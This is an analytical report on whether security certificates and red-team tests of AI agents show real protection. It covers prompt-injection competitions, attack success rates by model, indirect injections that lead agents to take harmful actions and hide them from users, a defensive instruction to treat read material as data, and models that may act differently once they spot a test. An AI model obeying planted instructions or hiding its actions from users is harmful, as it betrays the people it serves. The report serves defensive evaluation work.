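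Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an earlier Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been over 99%. Some situations are probably easy to exploit, while in others the attack keeps failing however often the attacker tries. A buyer should therefore ask for the measured result after many attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

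### The public competitions

Much of the public evidence on attacks against agents comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that also sells attack tests. The first large competition took place from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, hosted it, and Gray Swan brought in its US counterpart as a co-judge (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants tried to make agents break the rules of their deployment. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the competition, gives the example of an agent opening another patient's medical record.

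In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, sponsored by the UK institute and several AI developers. An indirect injection is planted in material the agent reads, like the fake message from head office in a delivery note. The figures below for the 2025 challenge come from Gray Swan and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*, and those for the Arena from Dziemian and colleagues.

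| | Agent Red-Teaming Challenge (spring 2025) | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models with at least one successful attack | All | All |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

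The similar success rates are partly a coincidence, since the second competition set a harder task. In most Arena scenarios, an attack succeeded only if software confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and an AI judge then found that its reply to the user hid what had happened. But attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation up to the point where their text came in and knowing exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for one-step attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often agents are successfully attacked in ordinary use.

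Attack success rates differed widely between models, at 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' general ability explained little of the difference. Attacks kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants showed no sign of running out of effective ideas.

Some of the paper's authors work for developers whose models took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That is a conflict of interest, but the organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't go easy on a particular company. A more serious weakness is that a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so small differences between models mean little. Most of the models also ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool.

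*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by CAISI, the AI-testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, confirms the main result. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts, and at least one succeeded against each of the 13 models. CAISI contributed to the analysis, so this is an official endorsement, not an independent replication. CAISI concludes that security tests have to keep changing, because attackers tailor their methods to each target.

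The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. This is the most useful result for anyone who buys a test, because a tester who collects attacks from weak models will make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

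The researchers also found 63 nearly identical attacks, all built on one template, that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These are a real example of variants that succeed or fail together, so a tester would be badly wrong to count them as 63 separate pieces of evidence. A shop that had tested for everything except this template could have had a perfect record until someone found it.

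*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, the paper on the 2025 challenge, reports success rates near 100% for a benchmark that its researchers built from attacks that had already succeeded in the competition. Those rates don't measure how often a new attempt would succeed, for which 3.4% is the better guide.

### Results for current models

Newer models resist old attacks much better. The most recent detailed comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, November 2026). Reflection, which develops models that anyone can download, planted one fixed message in material that an agent reads, such as an email, and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's request. It used two sets of tasks, with 949 attacks on each model in the first and 560 in the second. It then repeated the tests with a short paragraph added to the agent's instructions, telling it to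 treat such material as data and ignore any orders in it.

| Model | First set | First set, with the paragraph | Second set | Second set, with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

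A zero here is a good result for this one message. The 949 attacks all used the same template, so as evidence about other attacks they amount to a single test. After one clean test, the upper bound on DeepSeek's failure rate is 95%, whereas it would be about 0.3% if the 949 attacks were independent. Reflection warns that 0% does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks. The comparison is still useful for rejecting a model, because an agent that obeys a well-known trick nearly half the time should not handle refunds without further protection.

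Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with software that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Single attempts at prompt injection rarely worked, but the software could find a successful attack for most scenarios if it kept searching. Gray Swan had trained the software against Claude models, so an attacker who prepared specifically for Beam might do better.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that, among the closed models, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Arena now succeed against recent versions of Gemini and some versions of Claude. It also reports that a more capable adaptive attacker could still reliably fool models with good records on fixed tests, and that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the three best performers in the table above, had remarkably low resistance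 to this attacker.

An attack success rate measured in one setting may not hold in another, even for the same model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, attackers got through 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A retailer whose agent clicks through a supplier's website should not quote the coding result to its customers.

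### How a test becomes a formality

A company that needs a certificate every year has reason to prepare for the test rather than for real attackers, and the easiest way is to learn the test scenarios. If the testers use the same 50 attacks each quarter, the retailer's engineers can block those 50 without fixing the underlying weakness. The agent would then pass all four of AIUC-1's quarterly tests each year, but the results would provide very little information about its security.

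Testers can prevent this by keeping some scenarios secret and writing new ones for each round. They should report results on old and new attacks separately. An agent that resists every attack from last quarter but fails against 6% of the new ones has probably learned the wording of the old attacks. Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times in 2026 with this problem in mind. It also gives developers the successful attacks on their models, which helps them fix the weaknesses but makes a later good score on those attacks weaker evidence of security.

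The model may recognise a test without being told. Reflection acknowledges that a model which identifies a scenario as artificial may behave differently in real use. To reduce this problem, it has Beam run a real vending business in its New York office, and the evaluation company Andon Labs will turn selected moments into replayable scenarios. A retailer can do something similar on a small scale by building tests from real orders, with the personal details changed, instead of orders from "Test Customer" for one "Test Item".

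A retailer can also pass by submitting a specially hardened version of its agent. This takes little work. In Reflection's results, one paragraph of instructions cut the attack success rate against Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. If the paragraph stays in the live agent, the improvement is real. But if an engineer deletes it after the test because the agent has begun to ignore customers' legitimate delivery requests, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use. The tester should record a fingerprint of the instructions and settings, compare it with the live system on the day of the test, and check again on an unannounced date.

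An agent can also resist attacks because it completes few tasks. Reflection found few successful attacks on Nemotron 3 Ultra partly for this reason. In the second set, the model completed only 21.7% of tasks even when nobody was attacking. A refund agent that refuses everyone would score well on a test that counts only thefts. The plan should therefore include honest customers and set a minimum share of them who must get their refunds.

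A pass mark leaves more room for choice than it appears to, because the same results can produce very different percentages. In the Arena, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or 35%. A supplier could truthfully advertise either number. The choice of denominator matters just as much, since the Arena's 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. If the supplier says only that its agent "passed", a buyer can't tell which measure the testers used or what threshold they set. The remedy is to set both in writing before the test and publish them with the underlying counts.

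A company can also keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Suppose 1% of attempts against the agent succeed and the pass mark is no success in 100 attempts. The agent has a 37% chance of passing by luck. If the retailer can run the test five times and show customers only the best result, the chance of having a pass to show rises to 90%. The contract should require the tester to announce each test to the buyer before it starts and to report every result, including those from tests the retailer stopped early.

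Even honest tests can all miss the same weaknesses. AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assessors or testing methods could cause "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC, which runs the technical tests for its own certificate. Gray Swan is in a similar position, because it holds the competitions, trains its attack software on the results and sells tests that use the software. That combination probably makes it good at testing. But if a payment company's suppliers all use the same tester, occasionally paying a different one could reveal weaknesses the first one missed.

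### Why permission limits may matter more

The retailer can spend money to make the agent harder to fool or to limit what a fooled agent can do. In this made-up example, each attempt to fool the agent has an independent 0.5% chance of success, and one success lets the thief take $50,000 before anybody notices. The retailer can buy a model ten times harder to fool, or keep the old model and set a daily limit of $3,000 in the payment system, which caps the loss over an unwatched weekend at $6,000.

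| | Average loss after 10 tries | After 1,000 tries | After 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | $2,440 | $49,700 | $50,000 |
| Model ten times harder to fool | $250 | $19,700 | $49,700 |
| Daily limit | $290 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

The better model and the limit work about equally well against an amateur who gives up after ten tries. Against a persistent thief, the better model mostly delays the loss, while the limit keeps working. The limit holds even if the agent obeys everything the thief writes, so the retailer doesn't have to guess how clever he will be.

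Limits on what an agent can do are also easier to verify than the model's resistance to being fooled. An assessor can check a daily refund limit by requesting a refund that would exceed it, but even thousands of failed attempts to fool the model don't show that a new attack would fail. Someone could still get the money another way, so testers should also try every other tool the agent can reach.

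Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the Arena. Because single attack templates worked across so many models, they recommend restricting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part that chooses actions. At the retailer, one program could read the delivery notes and customers' emails and fill in a form with a few fixed choices, such as "damaged", "late" or "wrong item". The part that issues refunds would see only the form. A customer could still lie about a damaged parcel, but the form would have no field for a fake order from head office.

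Reflection applied the same principle to its vending business. Andon Labs enforces spending caps outside the model and requires a person to approve bank transfers. It also counts what Beam attempts, so the people studying Beam can still see bad behaviour that the caps block.

A limit on money doesn't stop the agent from revealing a customer's address to a stranger. To prevent that, the retailer has to restrict which records the agent can open, ideally to the order under discussion. A limit also doesn't stop false claims small enough to fit under it, so the retailer still benefits from a model that is hard to fool. Tight limits can also delay legitimate refunds. After a faulty batch of kettles, these could use up the $3,000 by noon, and a malicious customer could use it up on purpose to make everyone else wait.

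The loss also depends on how long the theft continues. A thief who takes $3,000 a day for two weeks gets $42,000, which is close to what he would have stolen without the limit, so the test plan includes a deadline for staff to notice and pause the agent. The testers can measure the response time by starting one attack without telling the people on duty and timing how long somebody takes to stop it.

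## Checking whether certified organisations are better protected

An attack test shows how an agent held up against its testers, but not whether companies with certified agents later lose less money to real thieves. To find that out, researchers would have to compare incident rates at certified and uncertified companies. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI agents.

There is hardly any data for checking whether certified organisations are better protected. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and 2026. In 336 of these, an agent built on generative AI took an action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that the 24% reflects the mix of records they collected, which includes research demonstrations, and does not measure the risk of running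 an agent. Calculating a breach rate would also require a count of the agents that ran all year without trouble, which a catalogue of failures leaves out.

A useful study would also have to be large. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones suffered a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 1,140 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025, so it may be years before anyone can find that many comparable agents.

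Older certificates have a longer record than those for AI agents. Studies of them cover ordinary computer security, payment cards, websites and hospitals, but still show what can go wrong when a buyer treats a certificate as evidence of protection.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The most favourable evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, a company answers an online questionnaire, its board signs off the answers, and a certification body reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Both certificates last a year.

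The five controls came from an analysis of real attacks. In *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written for the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Anne W says the agency's forerunner investigated attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of these controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Outside experts suggested many additions. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, officials asked whether each one would make a tangible difference against an attacker who uses publicly known tools over the internet. They recognised that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive, and kept the original five.

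In October 2024, the UK's cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, announced that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. In the government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she said the government had always believed that the scheme improved security and "we can now prove that it does".

Anne W explains that the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate, but she doesn't give the number of policyholders, the number of claims or the method. A year earlier, the NCSC had put the reduction at 80%, based on claims from 2022. Without the counts, an outsider can't tell how reliable either percentage is. For example, if 1,000 uncertified policyholders made 25 claims, two claims from 1,000 certified policyholders would be 92% fewer and five would be 80% fewer, so three claims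 could account for the whole difference between the two announcements.

It is also unclear who the uncertified policyholders were. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, describes them as organisations with the same policy but no certificate. But *Cyber Liability Insurance*, published by IASME, the company that runs the scheme, presents the policy as a benefit of certification for British organisations with a turnover below £20 million, with cover of up to £25,000. Some certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had better insurance elsewhere, and others may forget a policy that came free. Both groups would make fewer claims under the policy for the same number of breaches.

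The evaluation measured opinions rather than breaches. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held the certificate and 516 that never had. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the organisations that had never held it were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators said was probably overconfidence. The holders' confidence is therefore poor evidence that the scheme works.

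In the same survey, 8% of 315 users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage the risk from suppliers, 35% had not, and 57% couldn't say. Clark said that organisations which require the certificate from suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". She may have had other data, but the evaluation published that day offers little support for the claim.

The case for the controls themselves is stronger. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which found that the five controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. This is evidence of design effectiveness only. A company that certified itself in January and stopped installing updates in March would get little of the benefit.

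### How a useless certificate can look effective

Users also told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the five controls without the certificate. If they are right, certification mostly identifies organisations that were already careful. Because of this selection effect, certified organisations could be better protected than uncertified ones even if certification did nothing to protect them.

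Suppose 1% of careful firms and 6% of careless firms suffer a breach each year, whether or not they hold a certificate. Careful firms are more likely to apply for certification, so they make up 80% of certified firms but only 40% of uncertified firms.

| | Careful firms | Breaches among them | Careless firms | Breaches among them | All breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 certified firms | 800 | 8 | 200 | 12 | 20 (2%) |
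| 1,000 uncertified firms | 400 | 4 | 600 | 36 | 40 (4%) |

The certified firms have half as many breaches, but certification has not prevented any breaches. A supplier could still truthfully advertise that certified firms are 50% less likely to suffer a breach.

A payment company that knows nothing else about two retailers would still be right to prefer the certified one, since its yearly risk of a breach is 2% instead of 4%. But if the payment company demands the certificate from everyone, the careless firms will get one too. All 2,000 firms will then be certified, 3% of them will suffer a breach each year, and buyers will no longer be able to use the certificate to choose between them.

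Selection is a serious possibility for Cyber Essentials because the few organisations that take part are unlikely to be typical. The Record reported that just over 31,000 held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than five million that were eligible. However, 35% of the users in the government's evaluation had first become certified mainly because a government contract required it, so they may not have been unusually careful.

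Selection alone probably doesn't explain a difference as large as 92%, though. If careful firms have a breach rate of 1% and careless firms 6%, selection could produce a reduction of at most 83%, and only if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified firm careless. To reach 92%, careless firms would have to make claims at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones. The scheme may therefore well prevent some breaches, unless the insurer's two groups differ in some other, unexplained way.

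Reverse causation can also distort the comparison. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium-sized and large organisations over several years. Those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to improve on the five Cyber Essentials controls by a later interview. If organisations also apply for certificates after a breach, a comparison that counts past breaches will make certification look harmful.

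Economists working with survey data from Israeli firms used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive to try to separate the effect of precautions from the tendency of breached firms to invest in security. After allowing for how attractive each firm was as a target, they found that firms with more security controls were less likely to suffer a breach. This suggests that controls help, but it doesn't show that certification leads firms to install more of them.

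### What is missing for ISO/IEC 27001

There seems to be no sound study of whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduces breaches, and some of the available material is weak evidence. For example, PECB, a company that sells training in the standard, published a white paper titled *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The absence of certified companies tells us little about whether certification works, because certificates were rare. PECB itself counted fewer than 24,000 worldwide in 2014. If 5% of large companies had held one, a list of 20 large breaches would have had a 36% chance of including no certified company, even if certification made no difference.

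In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations using 40 major breaches. This sample omits every organisation that avoided a breach, so it can't show whether certification lowers the risk. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) asked 125 certified German companies about their motives, difficulties and experiences with the standard, but had no uncertified companies for comparison.

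Investors' reactions are easier to measure than breaches. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) reports that share prices rose after 145 Cyber Essentials awards and fell after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 awards. Investors may have thought the more extensive ISO/IEC 27001 certification cost more than it was worth. They had no special knowledge of whether the companies were harder to attack.

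A small result from the Cyber Essentials evaluation is more informative. Among 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five basic controls. The percentage is rough because it represents about 22 organisations and relies on their own reports. But it is consistent with ISO/IEC 27001, which lets each organisation decide how to treat its own risks, so one with a well-run risk committee can still take two months to install an urgent update.

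### The deliberately flawed shop

For payment cards, researchers tested the certifiers directly. Shops that accept cards must follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. The largest shops need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire and pay a company to scan their website from outside every three months.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a realistic online shop and put 35 known flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the industry's rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers then ordered scans from six companies as ordinary customers. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another, until the shop was certified.

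| Scanner | On the industry's approved list? | Flaws found in the first scan, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop with serious flaws. None detected that customers' login details were sent without encryption. Price was a poor guide to quality. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 a year and gave the same result as Scanner 4, which cost $495.

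Some of the misses are understandable, because certain flaws are hard to detect from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners missed most of the same ones. Passing the shop after finding a flaw is harder to excuse. All six scanners detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required a repair, although the industry's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure. Rahaman and colleagues point out that strict scanning may drive away customers who get tired of failing. They conclude that five of the six scanners broke the guidelines, but their paper's abstract says all six did.

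The researchers also ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 live shops and found that 1,031 of them (86%) had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed, without checking, that most of these shops had passed a scan, because banks require one. The 86% figure also overstates how exposed the shops were. The most common of these flaws, found on 760 sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from other websites, which takes an attacker some effort to exploit, and only 59 shops had left a database open to the internet.

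This study shows that a shop could get a certificate while it had serious flaws. The researchers didn't count breaches or examine unscanned shops, so the study doesn't show that the scans were useless. Even with the weakest scanner, the researchers had to repair three flaws to pass, including a database without a password. The results date from 2019, and the card industry has since revised its standard.

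The questionnaires are harder to check than the websites. Rahaman and colleagues found that an outside scanner could automatically verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the longest questionnaire. The other answers are a weak basis for a score because they depend largely on the shop's honesty and competence, as MORSECORP's score with the Pentagon did.

### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

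Careless organisations can also be more likely than careful ones to become certified. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their mailing lists and installed their programs to see what happened.

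Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more opportunities to fail tests of trustworthiness. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts. When a tester gave it an email address, that address received 485 messages a week from many different senders.

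Edelman explains this with Bayes' rule. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

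The problem apparently grew over time. None of the 28 sites that held the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 holders in January 2006 were. Both figures are based on the assumption that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor examined them. The increase suggests that well-behaved early members gave the seal a reputation that worse sites later benefited from.

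In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that the process required some work, but not that the sites behaved well afterwards. TRUSTe's better defence was that its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could obey them all and still get a bad rating from SiteAdvisor. Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. His result is still bad news for visitors, who probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct.

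BBBOnLine's seal, which required more detailed checks of applicants, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the uncertified rate, though chance could explain the difference. The programme also had trouble finding customers. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed to new applicants. A certifier that examines every applicant carefully may remain too small to have much effect.

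### Hospitals that adopted security in name

Angst and colleagues (2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them with 938 data breaches. They distinguished "substantive" adopters, which build security into their daily work, from "symbolic" adopters, which buy it mainly to meet outside expectations. Adding security technology did not by itself lead to fewer breaches. The technology worked better at substantive adopters, and the benefit took time to appear.

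This is close to a direct test of paper compliance, but it has an important weakness. Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the hospitals by characteristics such as size, age and ownership, and did not observe how their staff worked. If small hospitals had more breaches for some other reason, such as a shortage of technical staff, the model could wrongly show this as an effect of symbolic adoption.

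Kwon and Johnson (2018) studied a federal programme that paid hospitals to use electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it met a set of requirements, including an analysis of its security risks. Unlike an accountant's attestation in SOC 2, this was the hospital's own statement. They paired hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't, and compared how the number of breaches changed in each group. This removes any difference in carefulness that stays constant over time, but not the effect of a new security chief who arrives in the same year as the attestation.

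Soon after attesting, hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders, but they did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell, so counting only the first year would have led to the wrong conclusion about accidental breaches. The early rise might reflect mistakes with unfamiliar software, or hospitals might have become better at noticing accidents. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by staff.

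### Why practice can drift away from the documents

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because customers, regulators and the public expect them. A safety committee makes a company look well run, which helps it win contracts whether or not the committee makes anyone safer. If the formal rules get in the way of daily work, managers can separate the two, so that the committee still meets but staff work as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

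Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. The retailer's policy might require an employee to review every refund above $200. On a busy day she approves 90 requests in an hour without opening them. Her manager sees a complete list of approvals, the auditor samples 25 and finds all of them signed, and nobody has a reason to ask how long she spent on each.

Power, an accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing encourages organisations to produce paperwork without changing how they work. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems for controlling itself. The organisation then produces whatever makes those systems easy to examine, such as forms, sign-offs and minutes. Power also described the opposite danger, that an audit changes the work because staff neglect whatever the auditors don't measure. For example, a refund team that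 reports its approval times but not its mistakes might neglect accuracy.

The best reply to this pessimism is that a company can start following a rule it first adopted only on paper. Once the rule is written down, an employee can complain that nobody follows it, and a new manager may take it seriously. The delayed fall in accidental hospital breaches is consistent with this, as are some accounts in the Cyber Essentials evaluation. Kirbys, a firm of solicitors in Yorkshire, now discusses cybersecurity at a monthly meeting, and Cafcass, a public body that advises family courts, installs security updates within 14 days. Pye Tait Consulting also reports that 76% of users had taken steps beyond the five controls.

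These are the organisations' own accounts, and the evaluators chose the case studies to illustrate the scheme. The theory and the reply can also both be right, since some organisations will change their habits and others won't. A buyer can tell which kind its supplier is by asking for evidence that exists only if people follow the rule, such as the refund requests that the reviewer rejected last month. A reviewer who has approved 10,000 requests and rejected none probably isn't reading them.

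### Whether a short list of technical controls works better

Cyber Essentials has the most favourable figures of these schemes and the shortest list of requirements. Its requirements are also concrete. An assessor can check whether a laptop has the latest security update, but two assessors could disagree about whether a company's risk analysis is adequate. One possible explanation for the figures is that certification works when it requires a few specific controls and someone checks them technically.

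The evidence supports only part of that. The free insurance comes with the basic certificate, for which companies assess themselves and nobody tests their computers. The 92% figure therefore can't be evidence for technical checks unless most of the certified policyholders also held Cyber Essentials Plus, which is less common. The insurer could help by publishing claims for the two levels separately. If Plus holders made far fewer claims than similar companies with the basic certificate, the case for testing would be much stronger.

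The payment-card scans don't fit this pattern. They were technical and specific, yet shops with up to 25 flaws still passed. A scan is of little use if the scanner reports an open database and issues the certificate anyway. Similarly, measuring instruments were of little use to Gujarat's pollution auditors while the factories chose and paid the auditors. BBBOnLine doesn't fit the pattern either. It had about three dozen rules and relied on people to apply them, yet its members looked better than TRUSTe's. This seems to be because BBBOnLine examined applicants instead of taking their word.

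So the argument for a short list rests largely on one scheme and an insurance figure that outsiders cannot check. A short list is still a sensible way to design a certificate, because a buyer can verify five specific controls at a supplier but will never work through 340 questions. How the controls are chosen may matter more than their number, since five that would have stopped real attacks would be much more useful than five chosen for convenience.

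*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) begins a similar exercise for AI. It reviews 52 public incidents involving agents and language models, dating from 2016 (Microsoft's chatbot Tay) to January 2026. It classifies 40 of them (77%) as fully preventable by working controls around the model, such as limits on tools, input and output filters, isolated environments for running code, and monitoring of the agent's actions.

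This is a reasonable starting point for a short list, but 77% is probably too optimistic, because a missing control is easy to name after an incident. The classification also assumes that each control works, which is more likely for a payment limit than for an input filter. The paper is itself an argument for such controls, so someone with no stake in that argument should repeat the classification.

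A large payment company could test whether such a list prevents theft. Suppose it decides that every retailer with a refund agent must give the agent its own restricted login and set a daily limit in the payment system. It could require a randomly chosen half of the retailers to comply this January and the rest next January, then compare thefts in the year between. Both halves would include careful and careless retailers, so selection could not explain the result. With 1,140 retailers in each half, the company would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the yearly theft rate from 4% to 2%.

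## Reading a certificate before relying on it

A payment company that has to decide this month can't wait a year for such a trial, so it must judge the documents the retailer sends. A dispute over Delve, an American startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, suggests what a careful reader can detect.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that collects a client's evidence and prepares its documents for an outside auditor. In late December 2025, an anonymous email warned a few hundred clients that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. *Delve* (DeepDelver, March 2026) analyzes the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pen name of someone who claims to work for a former Delve client and to have investigated with people from other clients.

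DeepDelver alleges that Delve fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, and 493 of them included the same sentence about security software on staff computers. This repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sentence comes from the section in which a company describes its own systems, and a company may use a template for that.

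The test results are harder to explain. In all 259 Type 2 reports, the auditor supposedly could not test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same word missing each time. All 259 also recorded that the company had lost no customers during the period, which DeepDelver gives as three months. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for that long, the chance that all 259 did so would be less than two in a million.

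Even so, a draft with provisional results does no harm if the auditor later tests the controls and corrects it. The dispute is therefore about what happened between the draft and the final report. DeepDelver compared the two versions for the company Ziina, found that only a digital signature had changed, and says the same is true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. Any former client could check this by comparing its own draft with its final report.

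### What Delve admits

Delve answered the main charges in *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March. About two weeks later its chief executive, Kaushik, went further in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's position |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | Delve exposed clients' confidential reports | Admits that human error made the spreadsheet public; later also blames an attacker for taking it |
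| Auditors' conclusions | Delve wrote them in advance | It provides drafts, and licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Identical text | Delve generated the reports from one template | Companies that follow the same standards use similar wording, and the auditors supplied the templates |
| Evidence | Delve supplied fake minutes and risk assessments | These were starting points for clients to edit |
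| Audit firms | Two "certification mills" handled over 99% of recent clients | The firms were independent and accredited; Delve later removed firms that fell short of its standards, without naming them |

Shared templates explain why two companies list the same controls, but they would explain identical results from 259 auditors' tests only if nobody had yet filled in the real results.

Kaushik apologised, wrote that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short", offered clients free new audits, and stopped all automation that interacts with audit work. Stopping the automation confirms that it existed, but is not an admission that evidence was fabricated. He also believes that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal data and smear the company. That may explain how the files got out, but it doesn't affect whether their text is identical.

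Clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to competitors, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Around 3 April, the startup investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026). These decisions do not prove fraud, and as of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have made a finding against Delve or the audit firms.

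According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never opened the report. Others asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's employer had no penetration test, only an automated scan for known flaws, and it lost several deals. This is one anonymous account from someone who admits keeping quiet about false answers, but it suggests that a buyer could expose an empty report by asking for one of the documents behind it.

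### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets an application, such as an AI agent, use many companies' models through one connection. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and also covered TechCrunch's reporting on Delve's role.

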